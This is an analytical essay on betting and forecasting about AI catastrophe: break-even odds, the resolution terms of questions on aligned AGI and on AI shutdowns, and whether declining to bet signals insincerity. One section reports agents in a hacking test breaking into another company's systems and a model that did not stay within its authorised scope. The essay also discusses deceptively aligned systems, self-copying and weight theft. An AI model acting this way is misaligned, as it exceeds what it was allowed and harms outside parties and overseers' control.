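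If Caplan's $100 could safely earn 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $129 over the 13 years of the bet. Yudkowsky would owe $200, so the bet breaks even if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. Someone who thinks the chance is higher should want Yudkowsky's side, and someone who thinks it is lower should want Caplan's. Grilo's bet with Colbourn doubled the money in about three years, which raises the break-even chance to nearly half.

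The design works less well for moderate pessimists. Someone who thinks the world has a 10% chance of ending within 13 years should agree to repay at most about $144. A sceptic who sees no risk at all would want at least $129. Any repayment between those figures suits both, but they are only $15 apart, so the bet differs little from an ordinary loan between friends. Even a small chance that the pessimist will be unable or unwilling to repay would wipe out the sceptic's gain. Extending the bet to 2100 would cover more of the disputed risk, but hardly any adult who bets today would be alive to repay.

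People can instead bet on what governments and companies do to prevent a catastrophe. One question from the interviews is whether, by 2050, there will be an international organisation that verifies standards for AI development, has at least $20 million to spend each year, and includes both the US and China. Bettors could collect their winnings as usual. But the part of the question closest to the crux still needs judges, because leaders of alignment organisations must agree that the new body's leadership understands the risk of extinction.

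Whether governments will act is also a different question from whether action would help. Governments may adopt strict rules only after AI has frightened them, so catastrophe could look more likely in worlds with strict rules even if the rules reduce the danger. Karger and colleagues make the same point about a carbon tax that politicians pass only once Florida is underwater. They propose asking forecasters how likely a disaster would be if a policy took effect immediately, and how likely it would be without the policy. The policy's value is the difference between the two probabilities, so halving a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth 100 times as much as halving a 1-in-100,000 risk.

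No policy takes effect immediately, so nobody can observe the answer. Karger and colleagues propose settling these questions by reciprocal scoring, so the forecasts would have all of that method's weaknesses.

### "No aligned AGI" by 2070

The expert's original suggestion for this question was five words long: "Aligned AGI does not exist". The final version resolves yes unless, by 2070, a single AI system meets all of these conditions:

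- *General knowledge.* It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in each of 57 subjects, and 90% on average.
- *Programming.* It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems on a named coding benchmark at the first attempt.
- *Alignment tests.* It performs well on the best available alignment tests, which a panel of experts chooses and assesses.
- *Expert belief.* In a survey of leading human AI safety researchers, the median respondent is at least 75% confident that the system is "truly rather than deceptively aligned". Fewer than 10% of respondents are less than 50% confident.

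The knowledge and programming conditions are easy to check. When the researchers wrote them, they noted that the largest version of GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on the knowledge test. But AI has improved so much since then that meeting these conditions probably no longer separates AGI from an ordinary chatbot. The rest of the question therefore depends on the panel and the survey.

The expert-belief condition puts the pessimist's main worry directly into the terms, which no benchmark question does. It also lets a small minority disqualify a system. In a survey of 100 people, ten who give the system less than a 50% chance of being truly aligned are enough, even if the other 90 are certain that it is. Some researchers may believe that nobody can ever rule out deception, and if they make up a tenth of the field, the question will resolve yes whatever happens.

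The answer would also be hard to interpret. The question could resolve yes because nobody built AGI, because AGI exists and is misaligned, or because it is aligned but researchers aren't convinced. These cases have very different implications for extinction. A misaligned system that deceived both the panel and the survey would make the question resolve no, so the pessimist would lose the bet in the situation they had warned about.

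McCaslin and colleagues put four of their questions on Manifold and Metaculus, but not "No aligned AGI". The four were those superforecasters had rated most highly, and superforecasters gave "No aligned AGI" a low rating. Its reliance on judges may not be why it was left out, since one of the four also depends on panels.

### An AI shut down for seeking power

The power-seeking question started as an expert's phrase, "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". Under the full terms, it resolves yes if, by 2050, developers attempt "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation". The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop and must first have autonomously displayed at least one of these behaviours: acquiring large amounts of computing power, taking control of a bank account, manipulating people, infiltrating infrastructure, interfering with weapons, copying itself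 or evading control, or hacking.

The versions of the question differ slightly. In the expert's phrase, a conflict causes the shutdown, but the full terms require only that the shutdown come "after" the behaviour. A summary elsewhere in the study says that developers "must attempt" to disable the AI, which sounds as if they have no choice, but the full terms include developers who act voluntarily. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* restores the causal link with "due to" in its title but keeps "after" in its terms, which also require credible sources to report the attempt.

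Events in 2026 tested these terms. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said that it had moved to contain them. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

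The argument for a yes is that the incident fits the question's terms. The agents hacked an outside company, and hacking is on the list. A leading AI model costs far more than $5 million to develop. OpenAI tried to stop the agents afterward, and the terms require only an attempt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the attack a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition, which resembles another item on the list. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the question was meant to detect warning shots.

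The argument for waiting is first that stopping a group of agents is different from "disabling" the model that runs them, which a company can start again the next day. The case for a yes depends on counting the model as the "AI system" for the $5 million and the running agents as the "AI system" for the shutdown. Shelving a release doesn't clearly disable anything either, since a company can keep using an unreleased model. A judge also can't combine the July agents' hacking with the September model's shutdown, because the terms require one system to meet both conditions.

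"Autonomously" is also open to dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports the view that OpenAI botched its test environment, and accepts that in some sense the AI was following its instruction to answer the test question. The post still concludes that this was a misaligned AI going rogue, because nobody had told it to attack another company. The agents' motive is a further complication. According to the newsletter Platformer, people first believed that the agents wanted the answer key, but investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers without it. This would puzzle a judge who thinks that power-seeking requires a desire for power, though a judge who applied the list literally wouldn't need to consider motive.

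Other question writers have tried to close these gaps in advance. A Manifold market about an AI resisting shutdown counts only resistance in the real world, and excludes behaviour that people deliberately elicited, for example in alignment research. If the power-seeking question had these rules, which it doesn't, the July attack would meet the real-world condition because it damaged a real company, but bettors would argue about whether a hacking test deliberately elicits hacking.

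On balance, the terms favour counting the behaviour, but it's unclear whether the shutdown counts. A clear yes would probably require OpenAI to retire a particular model because of something on the list. The question can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no before the 2050 deadline, so an unsure judge can leave it open and wait to see if a clearer case appears.

Neither platform that hosts the question is known to have ruled on it. Twelve forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave it a 70% chance in October 2024, and Manifold's price in May 2025 was 66%. Both forecasts came long before the attack, and silence since then would not mean that a platform had decided against a yes. A yes would also cancel Manifold's conditional bets on extinction priced at 13% and leave those priced at 45% in place, so the outcome for those bettors depends on how someone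 reads the word "disable".

Forecasters have found narrower questions about the attack easier to handle. In September 2026, 14 of them on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the agents would be confirmed before 2027 to have taken any of OpenAI's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A confirmed theft would be useful evidence about the power-seeking question, because an AI that copies its own weights has taken a step toward spreading itself.

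### How much rests on the judge

Resolving the question about deep learning revenue takes almost no judgement, because market research firms publish the figures. The power-seeking question requires someone to decide what counts as disabling an AI. "No aligned AGI" relies on a panel and a survey to decide whether a system is secretly deceiving the people assessing it, which is what the two sides disagree about. The closer the wording comes to the main disagreement, the more the result depends on the judge. The pay-first bet on extinction avoids this only because nobody would be left to dispute the result if extinction happened.

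The judge's influence matters less if both sides trust the same person, as Karnofsky trusted Caplan to rule on their bet about economic growth. Such people are hard to find for bets on alignment, and a neutral outsider would have to rely on advice from researchers who have already taken sides.

Bettors can reduce the uncertainty by asking a possible judge to rule on past cases before they agree on odds. For example, a possible judge of the power-seeking question could say now whether the July 2026 attack counts, and why. If either side finds the answer absurd, the bettors can change the wording or the judge before any money is at stake.

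## Whether a position too vague to bet on is less sincere

Some people offer no terms for a bet even when they can choose the topic, the judge and the odds. Bryan Caplan treats this refusal as a sign of dishonesty and has called such intellectuals tricksters and frauds. A speaker is sincere if they believe what they assert about as strongly as they make it sound. Sincere people can be wrong or confused, so a muddled position is not by itself a reason to doubt that the person holding it is sincere.

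### Four positions that sound vague

Listeners use the word "vague" for four different situations, which look alike from outside because none of them produces a bet.

| Situation | Example | What happens when someone asks for details |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear claim | "AI will go badly for us" | The speaker can't say whether mass unemployment would count |
| Imprecise probability | "The chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2100 is somewhere from 5% to 40%" | The speaker knows what would count but can't settle on one number |
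| Late difference | "Life will look normal until AI ends the world within days" | The speaker knows what would count but agrees with rivals about the next few years |
| Refusal | "Wait and see, and you'll find I was right" | The speaker could be more definite and chooses not to be |

People often believe things they can't spell out, so a vague claim is weak evidence of insincerity. A listener may also mistake a definite opinion for a hedge, because studies of verbal probability found that people attach very different numbers to the same word.

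An imprecise probability is usually more definite than it sounds. In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how likely humanity was to be saved by what Yudkowsky called a "miracle", meaning a development that his model of AI didn't predict. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't find numbers helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one. Ngo then asked whether it was more or less than 10%, and Yudkowsky said less, which is a claim that others could dispute.

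Yudkowsky's view also shows that a position can be definite even if its predictions differ from its rivals' only late in AI development. Ngo asked him for the least impressive technology that his model strongly ruled out before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky named an AI that builds a microscopic system able to make two strawberries identical down to their cells. He would be wrong if an AI did this and humanity survived, but his claim implies almost nothing about next year.

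Only refusal bears directly on sincerity, because the speaker may be hiding how little they expect or believe. But some people refuse because they dislike gambling, have no time to draft terms, or fear embarrassment over a view they do hold. Yudkowsky gave Ngo a more unusual reason in a later conversation. He said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI, and he thought revealing them would harm the world if they were right, while an argument based on them would be unsound if they were wrong. An outsider can't distinguish this reason from an excuse, since someone with no ideas could say the same thing.

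Yudkowsky tried to make part of his case without the secret details. He suggested that learning almost any specifics about general intelligence would move people away from estimating AI's needs by analogy with biology. Ngo could test this claim without knowing the secrets, and he replied that learning specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would advance suddenly because humans had. After studying how humans diverged from chimpanzees, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the leap, and that AI training would not include one. Yudkowsky answered that AI has other advantages, such as running on more and more hardware, but admitted that he didn't know how to make the general argument for Ngo's case.

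Being more honest can also make a speaker vaguer. In September, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. In November he added a note saying he had put this incautiously and suggesting "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that" in place of "expect". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, which on most readings counts against the original sentence but hardly counts against the claim that he wouldn't have been surprised. If the weaker wording was what Yudkowsky thought, the original sentence was easier to bet on but less sincere.

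### What it shows when someone offers no terms

A speaker's failure to offer betting terms is evidence that they don't believe the claim only if sincere speakers offer terms more often than evasive ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they do. The table uses invented numbers to compare two situations. In both, observers initially think that 20% of speakers are evasive.

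| | Terms are hard to write | Terms are easy to write |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere speakers who offer no terms | 80% | 20% |
| Evasive speakers who offer no terms | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of evasion if the speaker offers none | 23% | 50% |
| Chance of evasion if the speaker offers some | 6% | 6% |

When terms are hard to write, 19% of all speakers are evasive and offer none (0.2 × 0.95), and 64% are sincere and offer none (0.8 × 0.8). The chance that a silent speaker is evasive is therefore 0.19/0.83, or about 23%, so the silence barely changes the observers' view. When terms are easy to write, evasive speakers who offer none and sincere speakers who offer none each make up 16% of all speakers, so the chance that a silent speaker is evasive rises to 50%.

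When a speaker offers terms for a bet, the chance that they are being evasive falls to about 6% in both situations, because sincere speakers are four times as likely as evasive ones to offer terms. So willingness to bet can be good evidence of sincerity even where unwillingness is poor evidence of insincerity.

A case belongs closer to the right-hand column when the claim is about the next few years, published figures would settle it, and the opponent has already drafted reasonable terms. It belongs closer to the left when the claim is about extinction, or when people in the speaker's field don't normally bet. The AI Bookie column's experience suggests that most AI researchers belong on the left, since they approved of scientific bets but almost never proposed any. Gary Marcus's challenge to Elon Musk is closer to the right, because Musk had named a year for AGI and Marcus had written out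 the tasks. But well-known people receive more challenges than they can answer, so they often don't respond, whether or not they believe what they said.

Repeated refusals to bet add less evidence of insincerity than they seem to. Someone may turn down ten bets on next year's AI because their view and its rivals make different predictions only about later years, and all ten refusals then have the same explanation. And if people know that observers treat any offer to bet as a sign of sincerity, an evasive speaker can propose a bet that no sensible opponent would take.

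### Counting the hits and not the misses

Suspicion is more justified when a speaker cites past events as support but won't say which future events would count against the view. By Bayes' rule, an event supports a theory only if its absence would count against the theory. A speaker can accept this without betting, but one who counts surprises as support while ignoring uneventful years overstates the evidence for the view.

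Paul Christiano made this kind of complaint in the 2021 exchange that led to the olympiad bet. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who think like Christiano, with examples such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a top Go player in 2016, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. Christiano found remarks about people "caught flatfooted" by such events "pretty frustrating and condescending", and thought it was hard to say who had been surprised unless both of them made predictions beforehand. He said that if their near-term forecasts turned out to agree, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim five years later that the world had looked the way Yudkowsky described.

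Yudkowsky thought the complaint applied equally to Christiano. While discussing possible bets with Christiano and Cotra, he said that he and Christiano each believed their own model followed from the present-day world, so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction about it. He also told Christiano that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect wasn't enough. Yudkowsky gave some credit to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who he thought had clearly predicted it in advance. He suggested that Christiano write down his view of the next five years and take credit if it came true.

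Christiano replied that his predictions all seemed boring to him, and that a list of them would mean little without a rival's numbers to compare. He proposed a way to test a general expectation of surprises. For example, the two could collect five possible events, each of which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and Christiano 5%. If none happened, the result would favour Christiano by (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to 1. If one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Someone who counted only the surprise that happened would claim 4 to 1.

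This method suits a person who expects frequent surprises but can't say which ones. When Ajeya Cotra suggested a similar bet on performance measures, Yudkowsky expected it to fail because he and Christiano would forecast from the same trends and have nothing to bet on. Cotra then suggested looking for questions about AI where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters and Yudkowsky was content to follow them. Yudkowsky welcomed this and said he would give Christiano credit for beating the superforecasters, even on subjects where Yudkowsky's own theory made no prediction.

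Yudkowsky's conduct only partly fits the suspicion. He named events that would favour Christiano, gave a number for the olympiad, and told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view, which Yudkowsky thought was close to Christiano's. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was "basically being honest" about not understanding how gradualists make predictions. He said that if they had agreed on every measurable question, he might have suspected Yudkowsky of using an ordinary view for the near term and a stranger one for the end.

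People who expect smooth progress can make the same mistake. After a surprising advance, they can usually find some graph on which it looks like a continuation of the trend. Gwern complained that people had done this with GPT-3.

### Whether a deep theory owes predictions

Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment depends partly on expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are, and divides its effort accordingly. He expects AI that can solve many new problems to end up working roughly like this. Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had made. He said it would be strange if a theory that supports such strong claims about things nobody can check yet didn't help predict things people can check now.

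Yudkowsky replied that such theories rarely produce novel predictions, because common sense has usually reached the same conclusions first. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex, for example. A sceptic will say that everyone knew that already, overlooking that without evolution, creatures might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. Yudkowsky also thought people had only two major examples of general problem-solvers to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He thought someone who declines to reason from these examples will still make predictions about AI, using some other, unstated theory.

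Ngo worried that an elegant theory makes people overestimate how strongly the known facts support it, and he regarded falsifiable predictions as nearly the only reliable protection. In a later comment, he wrote that they help him tell precise ideas from "evocative metaphors", and called this "the same type of rationality technique as asking people to make bets". He compared Yudkowsky's theory to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which Ngo thought was too loosely defined to yield robust predictions.

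Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was judging two kinds of idea by one standard. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but nobody expects calculus alone to find a planet. He thought people should ask whether calculus describes the motion of planets well, and likewise whether real AI systems come close to the abstraction. Ngo accepted the point about calculus but said he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to apply.

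Another commenter, John Wentworth, then made a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back again, which wastes energy if it does both at once. Wentworth predicted that researchers could assign a value to each chemical so that the cell holds back any reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. He hadn't seen any experimental results on this. He said a cell that broke the rule was probably using the energy for something nobody had noticed, but if people looked and found no such use, it would be a big strike against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful. Even a successful prediction about bacteria would be little evidence about AI, but the example shows that asking for predictions can draw out more than a theory's main advocate has offered.

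Ngo also distinguished between what Yudkowsky should believe and what outsiders should believe when they don't have time to examine his intuitions. Outsiders have less reason to trust a theory that makes no novel predictions. But the lack of predictions gives them little reason to think Yudkowsky is pretending, since he openly said that he would love to have some and didn't. He also said that he lowers his confidence when a theory hasn't passed detailed tests. Ngo could fairly ask by how much, since Yudkowsky still put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%.

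### Refusing to name a number

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person's credences, or degrees of belief, must be exact numbers. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argued that they must. He imagined a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many people would say they have no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

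Elga then considered two bets on some claim, offered one after the other. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Someone with an exact credence will always want at least one of them, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone whose credence runs from 10% to 80% can refuse both, because each is unfavourable at some credences in that range, and so give up the $5. Elga thought no rational person would do this knowingly. He also thought that attempts to repair the rules for imprecise credences failed. One such rule could require people who refused the first bet to accept the second, but Elga thought it odd for the earlier refusal to matter, since it no longer affects what the person stands to win or lose.

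Defenders of imprecise credence reject the conclusion. James Joyce argued in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision* (2010) that an exact number expresses more definite information than sparse evidence can justify. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied to Elga in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), arguing that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions and that his argument relies on assumptions that are too strong.

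Whether Elga is right doesn't matter much to a debate about sincerity. If he is, the person who refuses both bets has made a mistake about money but hasn't misrepresented what they believe. Still, an imprecise credence doesn't explain refusing to bet at every price. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe between 5% and 40% can reasonably refuse to bet at 20%. But they should accept a bet on catastrophe that needs only a 3% chance to break even, if they trust the other person to pay and could collect.

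### Theories that escape refutation

Karl Popper objected to theories that can explain any outcome. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he described one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. He thought Sigmund Freud's and Alfred Adler's psychological theories could explain both men equally easily. He concluded that the theories weren't scientific, but he still believed that much of what Freud and Adler said was important. He criticised Marx's followers on different grounds, arguing that their theory had made testable predictions that failed and that they had then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

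Imre Lakatos thought respectable scientists also protect their theories from failed predictions. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he imagined a physicist who sees a planet stray from the path Newton's laws predict. The physicist proposes an unseen second planet. When telescopes can't find it, he suggests that a dust cloud is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the instruments. He never gives up Newton's laws. Lakatos called the ideas that scientists keep the "hard core" of a research programme, and the assumptions they adjust to keep them the "protective belt".

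Lakatos judged a research programme by whether its adjustments led to new predictions, at least some of which came true. If they only explained away failures, the programme was degenerating. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they didn't deny its poor record. By that standard, a pessimist about alignment may keep the central claim while changing the story around it, if they admit the change. Yudkowsky did this when he and Ngo discussed his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. He had focused on AI improving itself and had not foreseen how far developers could get by just adding computing power. He called this a mistake, but maintained that self-improvement could still take AI much further.

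### Signs of sincerity that need no bet

People who don't bet can say what would change their minds. Before the olympiad result, for example, Christiano published how far a gold medal would move his forecasts. But a speaker risks nothing by stating conditions, and can choose ones that will never arise or leave out how much they would matter. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years using AI that greatly raised world output before the danger came. He added that no single principle ruled this out, but he didn't say how far such a period would change his mind.

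Giving something up for a belief is harder to fake than stating it. People who expect catastrophe soon may give up a career or stop saving for retirement. But they may also do so for friends, for admiration or for a cause that pays their salary. And someone who sincerely puts the risk at 2% may have no reason to live differently, so carrying on as normal doesn't show that they are pretending. A smaller stake can at least focus a person's attention. Yudkowsky considered putting his $6,000 retirement account into investments chosen by Christiano or his ally Carl Shulman, so that he would notice if their way of reasoning worked, though this would have tested their beliefs more than his.

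Observers can also compare what someone says now with what they said years ago, or to other audiences. Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that on his model this was "not particularly something I am supposed to know". This fits his claim that such abilities are hard to foresee, but it leaves little to check. Someone who has said the same thing for 20 years may have been right all along or may have stopped listening. Publicly explaining a change of mind, as Matthew Barnett did on AI timelines, is more convincing. But observers can recognise a change only if the earlier statements were definite enough to contradict.
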